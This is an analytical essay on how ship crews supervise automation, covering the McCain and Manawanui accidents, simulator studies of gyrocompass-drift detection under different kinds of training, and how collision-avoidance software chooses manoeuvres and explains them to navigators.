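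Nobody on the bridge worked this out in time. Each screen showed which station controlled the steering, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type. The captain recalled seeing that the rudders were centred while the ship swung left. Experienced ship handlers know that unequal propeller speeds can turn a ship, but nobody was checking what the second sailor did with the throttles. It is still unclear how the steering moved to the wrong station. The three sailors closest to the controls all denied moving it, and investigators found no sign of a malfunction in the system's logs.

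A large red button at the console would have returned steering to the helmsman. The NTSB found that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision (findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*). But the crew thought the button sent control to the stern (Professional Mariner, *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*).

The petty officer in charge of training the crew on the system had received less than an hour of instruction on it. Several sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with different equipment, and the Navy had not trained them properly on the new controls. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The 14 people on the bridge had also slept an average of only 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the sailor who took over the throttles had not slept at all that night.

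The Navy and the NTSB explained the accident differently. In *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), the Navy attributed it mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", though it added that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

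The NTSB's account is more convincing because it explains why a captain with 19 years in the Navy and a helmsman with six months both misunderstood the same controls. The captain made serious mistakes, including turning down advice to put a more experienced team on watch before entering the strait. But several sailors at different stations misused the system within three minutes, which suggests that replacing one of them would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

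General technical skill did little to help this ship's crew. The second-in-command told investigators that few of the ship's technicians understood the system and that they usually just restarted it. The Navy had waived a requirement to carry a technician with specialised training on it. The crew lacked knowledge of this particular system, such as what the red button did and what changed in backup mode. The captain chose the more manual mode without knowing which protections he was giving up, so the choice did not make the ship safer.

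The Navy later changed the controls. Crews surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who headed the Navy's ship programmes, called the touch-screen helm "overly complex". He said shipbuilders had a lot of influence over the bridge's design because no particular specification governed it.

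The Navy planned to install the first physical throttles in summer 2020. The programme would cover 32 existing destroyers as well as new ones, and include simpler touch screens. With physical levers, a sailor can see or feel that one throttle is further forward than the other, even on a dark bridge. Navy engineers also wanted information such as the heading to appear in the same place on every screen, so that sailors would not have to search for it after changing ships.

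### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people on board, was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from the reef (Crisp, 2025, *Final sinking report finds additional causes*). The ship was heading towards land, and the crew tried to change course with its azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push a ship in any direction. The thruster controls had no effect because the autopilot was still engaged (gCaptain, *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*).

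The crew of HMNZS Manawanui concluded that the thruster controls had failed. Their standard procedure for such a failure included checking that the ship was under manual control, but nobody checked, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The NZ Herald reports that the ship hit the reef at 11 knots and grounded several more times as it continued for several hundred metres.

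The crew disengaged the autopilot at 18:27, according to gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight*, and regained full control of the propulsion about ten minutes after losing it. The captain ordered the crew to abandon ship at 18:46. They got off, and the ship sank the next day.

The navy's Court of Inquiry named a series of human errors as the direct cause. Its final report, which the Defence Force summarised in *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), added twelve contributing factors. The underlying problems included deficiencies in training (The Maritime Executive, *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel*, 2025).

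These findings fit the organisational explanation best. The crew needed to know only whether the autopilot was on, not how it calculated its commands, and they already had a procedure for finding out. Engineering knowledge might even have misled them. When a control produces no response, the equipment may be broken or another system may be in command, and someone who knows many ways a thruster can fail may look for a fault first. Ruling out the autopilot would have been quicker, since the crew only had to look at its status or switch it off.

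A better design could have made the procedure less important. For instance, a warning that the autopilot was engaged could appear whenever someone moved the thruster controls. It is unclear from the official findings whether such a warning would have changed what the crew did, but it would have appeared just as they were drawing the wrong conclusion.

### What carries over to autonomous ships

John S. McCain and Manawanui were naval ships, which limits the comparison with merchant shipping. STCW does not apply to warships. The helmsman on John S. McCain had steered alone only six times, whereas a merchant master has spent years on watch. A merchant ship also doesn't need a mode that lets any station take over the steering in case of an attack. But Royal Majesty was a merchant ship, and its experienced officers misread the automation for longer than either naval crew did.

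None of the three ships was autonomous. Their systems followed a route, held a course or carried out orders, but did not decide how to avoid other vessels. In each accident, the crew could have found the mistake by checking one indicator: the letters on the GPS receiver, the station named on the steering screen or the state of the autopilot. There may be no such indicator when an autonomous navigation system misclassifies a fishing boat as a buoy. These crews therefore failed at an easier supervisory task than the master of an autonomous ship would have.

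To use technical knowledge, a supervisor must first suspect a fault and then have time to investigate. The officers of Royal Majesty had more than a day but suspected nothing. The crew of John S. McCain knew something was wrong but had only three minutes. Manawanui's crew probably had even less time before the first impact, since a ship at 11 knots covers half a nautical mile in under three minutes. A short drill would have suited both naval crews better than a course in control theory. The technical explanation remains open, though, because none of the investigations compared these crews with technically trained ones. A simulator experiment can make that comparison.

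The problem with Royal Majesty's alarm could recur on an autonomous ship that merges all its sensors into one picture. A supervisor who compares the ship's track with a position from the same merged data learns little about whether the data are right. Royal Majesty's officers could have used Loran-C, the depth of the water and the lights on shore, all independent of the GPS receiver. The supervisor of an uncrewed ship has independent evidence only if the designers provide separate sensors and show what they detect.

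The two naval accidents also show why it is hard to design the way a crew takes control. On John S. McCain a station could take the steering too easily, while on Manawanui moving the thruster controls did not take over from the autopilot at all. Requiring confirmation from both stations prevents accidental transfers but may delay a takeover in an emergency. If any movement of a lever takes control, a careless knock could switch off the autopilot. With either design, whoever is at the controls has to be able to see at once who or what is steering. This will be harder on a ship that can also pass control to a centre ashore.

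## A simulator test of technical against behavioural training

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (Chan, Golightly and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment at Newcastle University in which 60 navigators faced the same fault and only their training differed. Half watched a five-minute video about human behaviour, and the other half watched one about bridge technology. The behavioural video was much better at helping people notice the fault, but hardly anyone in either group worked out what was wrong. Chan's doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024), describes the same experiment and includes transcripts of both videos. The transcripts suggest that the result is less damaging to technical training than it first appears.

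### The exercise

Thirty of the participants were qualified officers, 20 junior and 10 senior. The other 30 were cadets who had spent at least 12 months at sea, and most were close to qualifying. All 60 were men. Fifteen officers and 15 cadets watched each video.

The behavioural video explained situational awareness, automation bias and complacency. It included a warning that faults in sophisticated systems would become rarer but potentially more harmful. The technical video described the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how each might be adapted for autonomous ships.

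Each participant then kept a 30-minute watch alone on a simulated container ship, which was heading due west (270°) at 18 knots on autopilot. Alarms sounded every five minutes, and the participant had a pack of routine paperwork to fill in. After 12.5 minutes the ship's main gyrocompass, the instrument that supplies its heading, began to drift. The autopilot kept the displayed heading at 270°, but the ship was turning to port by 1° a minute.

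The radar took its heading from the same gyrocompass, so it also showed 270°. Royal Majesty's position alarm had a similar weakness. But participants had other evidence. A second gyrocompass was working normally, the ECDIS gave GPS readings, the magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, and the clouds moved across the windows. At 25 minutes, an alarm warned that the ship was too far from its planned track.

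### How far the ship strayed

At 18 knots, a ship covers 0.3 nautical miles a minute. Multiplying this by the sine of the heading error gives its sideways speed. In the 12.5 minutes between the start of the drift and the alarm, the error grew steadily from zero to 12.5°, an average of 6.25°. Ignoring wind and current, the distance off track was then:

0.3 × sin 6.25° × 12.5 ≈ 0.41 nautical miles, or about 750 m

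By the end of the exercise, the drift had lasted 17.5 minutes, with an average error of 8.75°:

0.3 × sin 8.75° × 17.5 ≈ 0.80 nautical miles, or about 1.5 km

In mid-ocean this would hardly matter, but near a shoal or in a busy traffic lane it could cause an accident.

Chan gives the alarm limit as one nautical mile. By this calculation, the ship would have reached that distance about 32 minutes after the start, when the exercise was over. The researchers therefore seem to have set the alarm to sound at a fixed time, and on a real ship with the same limit it would have sounded about seven minutes later. The number of people who noticed before the alarm is a better guide to what officers would notice unaided.

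### Who noticed the drift

Eighteen of the 60 participants noticed the fault. Fifteen of them had watched the behavioural video and three the technical one. Nine of the 18 noticed it before the alarm. Even the fastest took 399 seconds, by which time the ship was nearly 7° off course, and the slowest noticed 45 seconds before the end.

| Group (15 people in each) | Noticed the fault | Noticed before the alarm |
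|---|---|---|
| Officers, behavioural video | 10 | 6 |
| Cadets, behavioural video | 5 | 2 |
| Officers, technical video | 3 | 1 |
| Cadets, technical video | 0 | 0 |

These counts follow from percentages in the article, which seems to swap two labels. It reports that 40% of the successful officers with the technical video noticed before the alarm, as did 33.3% of the successful cadets with the behavioural video. But only three people with the technical video noticed at all, and 40% of three is not a whole number. Exchanging the labels gives two of five cadets and one of three officers. Adding the six officers with the behavioural video then gives the correct total of nine who noticed before the alarm.

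Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap as large as 15 to three if the choice of video made no difference. In that case, the same 18 people would have noticed whichever video they watched, and only chance would determine how many of them were in each group. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n, the probability of exactly this split is:

C(30, 15) × C(30, 3) ÷ C(60, 18) = 155,117,520 × 4,060 ÷ 925,029,565,741,050 ≈ 0.00068

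Adding the more extreme splits (16 to two, 17 to one and 18 to none) brings the total to 0.00075. Including equally lopsided results in favour of the technical video doubles it to 0.0015. A gap this large would appear by chance about once in 660 experiments, so the difference between the videos is probably real.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim in Chan and colleagues' abstract that the behavioural groups did better "even when technical training participants were experienced seafarers". The claim holds among officers, where the behavioural group beat the technical group by ten to three (p ≈ 0.025). But cadets with the behavioural video beat officers with the technical video by only five to three (p = 0.68). A gap of at least this size would appear by chance about two times in three.

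The researchers also found no significant difference between these two groups and took this as a sign that training matters more than rank. It could equally mean that groups of 15 are too small to reveal a modest difference. Experience probably helped too, since 13 of the 30 officers noticed the fault but only five of the 30 cadets did (p ≈ 0.047). People with both experience and the behavioural video did best.

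Some other explanations had little support. The people who completed the most and the least paperwork both missed the fault, and those who noticed it did not report a higher workload. Participants who missed the fault scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on a quiz afterwards about the ship's speed and heading, the alarms and the surrounding traffic. The quiz mostly tested what people remembered rather than whether they doubted what a display showed.

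Those who noticed also expressed less trust in automated systems they had trained on. This might explain why they checked the autopilot, but they answered the question about trust after the exercise, so watching a system fail may have lowered their trust.

### Noticing a fault and diagnosing it

Noticing that something is wrong is a separate task from finding the cause. DMAIB quotes a 2010 IMO text on bridge alerts that lists the two separately, as recognising an abnormal situation and "identifying the origins of errors". An alarm for leaving the planned track helps only with noticing. It doesn't show that the gyrocompass is to blame, since wind, current or a jammed rudder could also push a ship off its track.

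Chan and colleagues recorded how far each participant got in dealing with the drift:

| Action | Behavioural video (30 people) | Technical video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the radar and bridge controls | Nearly two-thirds | One-third |
| Called the captain | 15 | 3 |
| Switched the autopilot to the second gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Asked engineers to test the steering gear | 2 | 1 |

Twenty-one participants recorded a fault in the ship's log, the step before calling the captain. The researchers counted only the 18 who also called the captain as having noticed it. The other three had noticed the fault in the ordinary sense, since they logged it, but Chan suggests that they may have been unsure how to deal with it.

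The behavioural group's lead almost disappeared after the call to the captain. The group led by fifteen people to three at the call, five to three at the second gyrocompass, and two to one at the last step. Chan concludes that the behavioural video also improved diagnosis, but a difference of one person is too small to support that.

Among those who called the captain, people who had seen the technical video did better at the next step, switching to the second gyrocompass. All three of them did so, compared with five of the 15 who had seen the behavioural video. The technical video may have helped with this step, but three people are too few to tell. All three were also qualified officers, while a third of the 15 were cadets.

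The researchers counted only the three people who completed the last step as having diagnosed the fault. This seems too strict, because there was nothing wrong with the steering gear. An officer who switches to the second gyrocompass and sees a different heading has already located the fault, so eight may be a fairer count. Even by that count, ten of the 18 people who called the captain did not find the cause.

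A watch officer facing a puzzling fault can sensibly call the master, who must then find the cause or decide how to keep the ship safe without knowing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about watch officers than about masters. It also provides little evidence about diagnosis, where technical knowledge should help most, because so few participants reached that stage.

### What the videos taught

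The technical video did not explain how a gyrocompass works, how it can fail or how to check it against another instrument. It presented ECDIS as a way to alter course quickly, and described radar as "consistently and accurately" reporting the ship's position. A participant who believed this had less reason to doubt the radar, which was showing the wrong heading. Five minutes on how one faulty compass can cause errors on several displays might have produced a very different result. A five-minute video also cannot replace a technical background, which takes years to acquire.

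The timing of the behavioural video may have added to its effect. Its viewers heard that automation fails and that people miss the failures, and minutes later they had to supervise an automated ship. Some may have taken the video as a hint that something was about to go wrong. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the timing was unrealistic and suggest repeating the test an hour, a day or a week after the training. Even a short-lived effect could be useful if officers saw a reminder before each watch, though they might stop paying attention to it after a few weeks.

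Every participant watched one of the two videos. Without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear whether the behavioural video made people more alert, the technical video made them less alert, or both. If the technical video lowered performance, the problem may have been the information in it about the equipment. Masters could still be struggling because they lack technical knowledge, and better technical teaching could still help.

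The experiment is also a limited test of masters. The ten senior officers included chief officers as well as masters, they were split between the two videos, and the researchers analysed their results together with those of the junior officers.

Thirty minutes is also much shorter than a normal four-hour watch, and participants knew they were in a test. Chan expects fewer officers to notice such a fault at sea, which seems likely because complacency has longer to set in.

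### An earlier test with two faults

Chan had previously tested 50 officers and cadets in the same simulator without showing them a video. In one 20-minute exercise, the rudder moved 7.5° to starboard and stayed there. In another, the gyrocompass drifted by 3° a minute, three times as fast as in the later experiment. A third exercise involved routine fire-alarm tests, with no threat to the ship.

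| Fault | Noticed | Noticed before the alarm | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder offset | 45 of 50 | 26 | 10 |
| Gyrocompass drift | 15 of 50 | 8 | 6 |

Chan attributes the low score on the gyrocompass to trust in automation, since participants dealt well with a mechanical fault but missed an automated one. But the two faults also looked very different. The radar showed the ship turning when the rudder moved, whereas both the radar and the heading display showed a steady course while the gyrocompass drifted. The rudder fault also set off its alarm sooner, after about four minutes compared with seven. Poor displays therefore explain the result at least as well as automation bias does. A warning when the two gyrocompasses disagreed would have made the drift much easier to notice.

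The rudder results also show that noticing a fault does not ensure that people diagnose it. Nine in ten participants noticed the ship turning, but only one in five completed the steps Chan counted as a diagnosis. Those steps included slowing the engine, so some may have understood the fault without completing every step.

Experience seems to have helped. The 14 qualified officers were just over a quarter of the participants, but they made up six of the ten people who diagnosed the rudder fault and four of the six who diagnosed the drift. More educated participants were also better at noticing the drift. However, they tended to be older and more senior, and Chan grouped them by level of education, not by subject, so the result cannot show whether an engineering degree helps.

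This study offers a rough substitute for the missing untrained group. Half of its qualified officers noticed the gyrocompass drift without watching any video. In the later experiment, two-thirds of the officers who watched the behavioural video noticed it, but only a fifth of those who watched the technical video did. The technical video may have reduced detection more than the behavioural video improved it. But the ships, rates of drift and exercise lengths differed between the studies, and with about 15 officers in each group, the differences in detection could easily be due to chance.

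### What seafarers want to learn

Before the simulator studies, Chan asked 100 seafarers in a written survey how to respond to faults like those in real accidents. Most chose suitable responses. The survey gave them all the relevant facts, while participants in the simulator had to notice the problem themselves. Many seafarers may therefore already know roughly what to do about a fault once they recognise it.

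Chan also interviewed 16 maritime professionals, all trained at least partly in the UK. They wanted officers to learn more about both behaviour and technology. They asked for simulator practice in recognising and diagnosing faults, and for a basic grounding in technology and electrical systems. One said officers might forget how to tie knots, "but they'll have to understand sensor technology". Another thought officers might need quite a deep understanding of how to take control back from a system.

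One interviewee said that an officer who lacks confidence in dealing with automation may see it do something odd but not intervene, assuming that such an expensive system is probably right. The Newcastle experiment did not directly test this. Technical knowledge could help such an officer act on a suspicion, even if it did nothing to prompt the suspicion. The three participants who logged the fault but did not call the captain might fit this description, although their reasons are unknown.

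Many interviewees would drop celestial navigation and paper chartwork to make room for new subjects, and Chan also considers them outdated. Dropping celestial navigation could remove a useful safeguard. Officers have long checked their compasses against the bearing of the sun or a star, and on a real ship this can reveal a drifting gyrocompass without relying on the electronic displays.

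## Collision-avoidance software and what a navigator can check

An officer can check a compass against the sun's bearing, which has one correct value, but there is no single correct manoeuvre to check collision-avoidance software against. Two competent masters may pass the same ship at different distances, and the software may pass it at a third, even when every sensor is working. To supervise the software, a master needs to know the passing distance it is set to keep and the rules it applies. A good display can show both. Navigators who have tried such displays mostly like them, but nobody has yet shown that the displays help them catch more bad manoeuvres.

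### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

The software tracks nearby vessels, which navigators call targets. It estimates each target's position, course and speed from radar and AIS, a system through which ships broadcast these details by radio. It then predicts the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance between its own ship and the target if neither changes course or speed, and the time until they reach it (TCPA).

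The software ignores most targets because they will pass well clear. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that reacts only to targets whose distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) and time to that point (TCPA) are both below set limits. For those targets, it works out what the collision regulations (COLREGs) require, such as a turn to starboard.

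The software then compares the courses and speeds the ship could take. Many planners use a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner with seven penalties: one for collision risk, two related to the collision regulations, two for leaving the planned course and speed, and two for changing course or speed since the last calculation. The planner repeats the process every five seconds.

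Patil and colleagues' planner treats the regulations as strict limits. If the rules call for a starboard turn, it excludes every option to port and picks the remaining option closest to the planned course and speed. If no option remains, it stops the ship.

### A crossing encounter

Suppose a ship is steering north at 15 knots. A target 4 nautical miles (nm) to the east and 5 nm to the north is steering west at 10 knots. The target is on the ship's starboard side, so if there is a risk of collision, the ship must keep out of the way and avoid crossing ahead.

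Let x and y be the target's distance east and north of the ship, and let u and w be the target's eastward and northward speeds minus the ship's own. After t hours, the square of the distance between them is (x + ut)² + (y + wt)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which this is smallest, and putting that time back into the expression gives the distance. These are the formulas that Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, give in vector form:

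TCPA = −(xu + yw) ÷ (u² + w²)

CPA = |uy − wx| ÷ √(u² + w²)

In this encounter x = 4, y = 5, u = −10 and w = −15, so:

TCPA = (40 + 75) ÷ 325 ≈ 0.354 hours, or about 21 minutes

CPA = |−50 + 60| ÷ √325 ≈ 0.55 nm

If the ship turns 30° to starboard, its velocity becomes 7.5 knots east and 13 knots north. If we ignore the turning time, u is now −17.5 and w is −13, so the CPA is about 1.63 nm, reached in 17 minutes.

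The CPA does not show on which side the ships will pass. On its original course, the ship crosses 0.67 nm ahead of the target's bow, while after a 30° turn it passes astern. A small turn of about 7° would reduce the CPA to zero and put the ships on a collision course. A 15° turn gives a CPA of 0.57 nm, almost the same as no turn, but the ship passes astern. Dietrich and colleagues define a version of the CPA with a plus or minus sign for cases where the side matters.

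If the limit for the closest point of approach (CPA) is set to 0.5 nm, the software does not turn for a ship predicted to pass outside that distance. A master who wants at least 1 nm of clearance may therefore see a ship closing from starboard and no turn. Unless the display shows the limit, the master cannot tell whether the software has missed the ship, miscalculated its speed, or is working as configured.

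*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) quotes a Nautical Institute guide that recommends a closest point of approach (CPA) of 2 nm in the open sea and 1 nm in restricted waters. Ships often pass closer than that. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) cites an analysis of 13 days of AIS data from Norwegian waters, in which ships that took avoiding action passed an average of 0.6 nm apart and typically acted 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point.

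The difference between 0.55 and 0.5 nm is also smaller than the likely error. Weber and colleagues note that IMO's standard for radar tracking allows an error of 0.3 nm in the CPA, at 95% probability. In this encounter, if the target's speed is 10.2 knots instead of 10, the CPA falls just below the limit and the software acts. If it is 12 knots, the ships collide. Patil and colleagues' planner allows for errors in position and speed by assuming the worst values within set bounds. This is safer, but it makes the ship turn for some targets that would have passed clear.

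### How the weights choose the turn

The master may also have to judge a turn the software does make. Suppose the CPA limit is 1 nm and the cost function has three penalties, with weights invented for this example. Each nautical mile below the limit adds 10 points, crossing ahead of the target adds 5, and each degree of turn adds 0.1.

| Option | CPA | Too close | Crossing ahead | Turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
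| Hold course | 0.55 nm | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 6° to port | 1.02 nm | 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 21° to starboard | 1.00 nm | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 30° to starboard | 1.63 nm | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The software would turn 21° to starboard, the smallest starboard turn that meets the limit. Without the penalty for crossing ahead, it would turn 6° to port, across the target's bow. This penalty therefore makes the ship follow the rule, but only if it is large enough compared with the other penalties.

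An experienced officer might still object to the 21° turn. Under Rule 8 of the regulations, a change of course should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily. Weber and colleagues advise developers to turn the ship until it points astern of the target, then bring it back gradually. The target here is 39° off the starboard bow, so even a 30° turn would be too small to follow that advice. A developer could add a penalty for small turns, but would first need to know that navigators use turns to show other ships what they are doing.

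### Rules without numbers

Rule 16 requires the ship giving way to take "early and substantial action". It gives no distance, time or angle, and Porathe points out that a programmer has to supply all three. The right numbers differ between an empty ocean and the Singapore Strait, where avoiding one ship can create a conflict with the next. *Safe Vessel Operations* treats the vagueness as desirable, because completely rigid rules would be infinitely complicated.

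Good seamanship is harder still to code. Rule 2 holds the crew responsible for precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" and allows them to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, but it does not define when danger becomes immediate. Choosing the right set of rules can also be difficult. In clear weather, one of two crossing ships usually gives way and the other holds its course, but ships hidden from each other by fog share the duty to avoid a collision. Porathe notes that an autonomous ship may be in clear air while the other ship is inside a fog bank.

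Porathe suggests learning the missing numbers from AIS records of real traffic, area by area. But local habits do not always follow the regulations. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the ferry kept out of everyone's way because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. Software trained on that ferry's tracks might give way when it should hold its course. Weber and colleagues add that AIS records omit the weather, radio conversations and boats without AIS, any of which may explain why a ship turned.

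Some planners cover very few of the collision regulations. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes a cost function that penalizes breaking only two rules, keeping right when meeting head-on and right of way in crossings. Those two may be enough for its test scenarios on city waterways, but a master would need to know which rules are left out before relying on the planner elsewhere.

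The vagueness of the rules also affects how these systems are approved. DNV tests them in simulation, and Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV say that it is a significant challenge to turn rules written for people into pass-or-fail criteria. A certificate therefore depends partly on how the testers interpret the rules, and the master may interpret them differently.

### What developers without sea time may miss

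Weber and colleagues argue that developers rarely have experience of handling many traffic situations. To show what can go wrong, they simulated ships steered by Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM normally suggests a manoeuvre and waits for an officer to accept it. The researchers set it to accept its suggestions automatically, a use Wärtsilä did not intend, and tested it in calm weather with good visibility.

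This version of AIM replaced the plain CPA limit with a safety domain, a zone around the ship that other vessels should stay out of. In one test, a container ship was due to cross about 0.5 nm ahead of a tanker. The container ship's software first classified the tanker as safe, then switched back and forth between safe and dangerous, and finally turned the ship to starboard. The tanker should have held its course, but it had a larger safety domain and also turned to starboard. The container ship then turned back to port. Each ship followed its own settings, but another vessel nearby would have struggled to predict what either would do.

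Several other results would worry a watch officer:

- When the researchers changed only the time limit, from 18 minutes to 12, 6 and 3, AIM suggested different kinds of manoeuvre, not just sharper versions of the same one.
- A ship meeting another head-on turned to port to avoid shallow water, against the rules. With other settings it turned to starboard but shrank its own safety domain, and in one case passed 260 m from the shallows.
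- In the overtaking tests, the ship being overtaken never held its course and speed, as the rules require.
- After each manoeuvre, AIM assessed the traffic afresh from its new route and kept no record of the encounter that had made it turn. Two ships could therefore keep reacting to each other's corrections.

AIM also labelled one suggested turn as both a last-moment manoeuvre and contrary to the regulations. Weber and colleagues say this makes no sense, because any manoeuvre that averts an imminent collision is acceptable. They suggest the label may reflect a lack of knowledge or just poor wording.

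The researchers also ran the software through three-ship scenarios that human navigators had already sailed in a simulator. The navigators' tracks were orderly, while many of the software's were erratic. However, the researchers compared the tracks by eye rather than with a measure of safety, and some combinations of settings also produced orderly tracks. Sea experience would not have prevented every fault, either. The software did not retain information about the earlier encounter, a design flaw that a good programmer could have noticed without experience at sea.

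Weber and colleagues also tested a much simpler program, SHIPMAN, which steers towards a point astern of a crossing ship. It starts turning at a range of 30 ship lengths (about 2.7 nm for the container ship in the simulations) and aims to pass five lengths astern (about 0.46 nm). An officer could learn this rule in a minute and use it to predict the turn, which is harder with a cost function. But SHIPMAN's fixed distances do not adapt to traffic or weather, so a turn the officer can predict may still be unsafe.

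### Swedish navigators try Wärtsilä's system

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, tested AIM in its intended role, with a person deciding whether to follow its advice. The participants were 19 male Swedish navigators, including seven final-year students, four instructors, three serving officers and two pilots. Each sailed three simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, while other participants steered the other ships.

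The researchers set AIM's CPA limit at 0.5 nm and its time limit at 20 to 24 minutes. With those settings, the ship in the example encounter would get no advice at the start.

Participants most valued a function called "play ahead", which shows how traffic will develop if the ship makes a given manoeuvre. Radar already has a simpler version. One participant was glad to leave the mathematics to the computer and use his own seamanship to evaluate the result. The preview assumes that the other ships keep their course and speed, so the navigator still has to judge whether they will.

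Trust depended heavily on first impressions. Participants whose own plan matched AIM's early suggestions tended to forgive a later mismatch. Those who saw a mismatch early quickly dismissed the system, and some called it potentially dangerous. Neither reaction is a good way to judge software. Agreement in an easy encounter shows little about how the software will handle a harder one, and it may encourage automation bias. An early disagreement might only mean that the software's CPA limit differs from the navigator's.

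Several participants described AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it produced its suggestions. They also worried that more information could overwhelm them. All agreed that AIM lacked seamanship. It assessed traffic from its own ship's position and ignored conflicts developing between other ships, which an experienced officer would consider.

Even so, almost everyone found AIM easy to use, and most said they would like to have it at sea. They wanted better training in their existing equipment, including how to deal with failures, more than they wanted new functions, and they did not ask for courses in algorithms. They also said that many ECDIS functions were poorly understood.

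These are opinions from group interviews, and the paper does not report whether AIM led to safer passing distances. Fifteen of the 19 already had a positive view of technical decision support. The scenarios had three ships and no wind or current, so AIM and the navigators usually agreed. The trial is therefore better evidence of what navigators want from such a system than of whether they would notice its mistakes.

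### Comparing a manoeuvre with an alternative

Jose and colleagues tested one way to make the software's choices understandable, a contrastive explanation of why it chose one manoeuvre over another. The software calculates the penalties for its chosen manoeuvre and for an alternative, then finds the penalty on which the chosen one compares best. It expresses that penalty in a short sentence, using terms a navigator recognises, such as a CPA in metres or a rule number. In the example above, the explanation for turning 21° to starboard instead of 6° to port would be that the port turn crosses ahead of the target.

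Four experienced mariners, who all held or had held a master's or chief mate's certificate, tried the system. Each watched videos of four encounters, with the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and one alternative drawn on a map, and then accepted or declined the proposal.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
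| Two ships, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

The participants found that the explanations helped them understand the system's reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. In the third encounter, three participants wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the regulations. The software could not communicate with other ships, so explaining its cost calculations could not resolve their objection.

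The explanations also took effort to read, and participants' ratings suggested a higher workload. One participant largely ignored the text in the first encounter because the drawn track was clear enough, while another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request. That is probably right for routine traffic, but a master who has not noticed a problem will not ask for an explanation.

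The study had four participants and every encounter included explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations led to better decisions. The participants could pause and rewind the videos, which nobody can do when taking over a real ship. The simulated vessel was an 8 m boat that could turn quickly, and the software had every target's exact position. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

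The method would help least in the worked encounter, because it produces an explanation when the planner first departs from its planned course or speed, which never happens with a 0.5 nm limit. Even if the master could ask why the ship was not turning 30° to starboard, the answer would be that holding course kept the ship closer to its route, since the example's cost function would separate the two options only by the penalty for turning. That answer would be true, but the master would still not know about the 0.5 nm limit. Participants suggested offering alternatives with different CPAs and times, which would be a partial remedy.

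### The Antwerp survey

Masters might also struggle with such software because they are uneasy with technology, especially if they are older. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) tested this in an online survey of students and professionals linked to the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or watch officers, and 31 had more than six years at sea.

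The respondents generally expressed little anxiety about technology. Their anxiety did not differ significantly by age group (p = 0.708) or by amount of sea experience (p = 0.219).

This is only limited evidence against the stereotype of the technophobic old captain. The study divided a small sample into five groups, one of which had only five people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who dislike technology may also have been less likely to finish an online survey about it. And the questions measured how people felt about technology, not how well they understood it.

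Respondents also assessed two traffic situations from still images, first on their own and then with advice from a "maritime assistant". The assistant's explanation showed how much speed and rudder had each contributed to its decision. Respondents found this easy to understand, but most did not change their plans after seeing it. Their trust in the assistant was almost the same in a simple encounter and a crowded one.

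The survey participants had little reason to change their plans, since the assistant was always right and their own answers were mostly right too. The survey therefore cannot show whether they would have rejected bad advice. Some raised that problem in their comments, warning about faulty sensors, false position signals and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

### What a master still has to know

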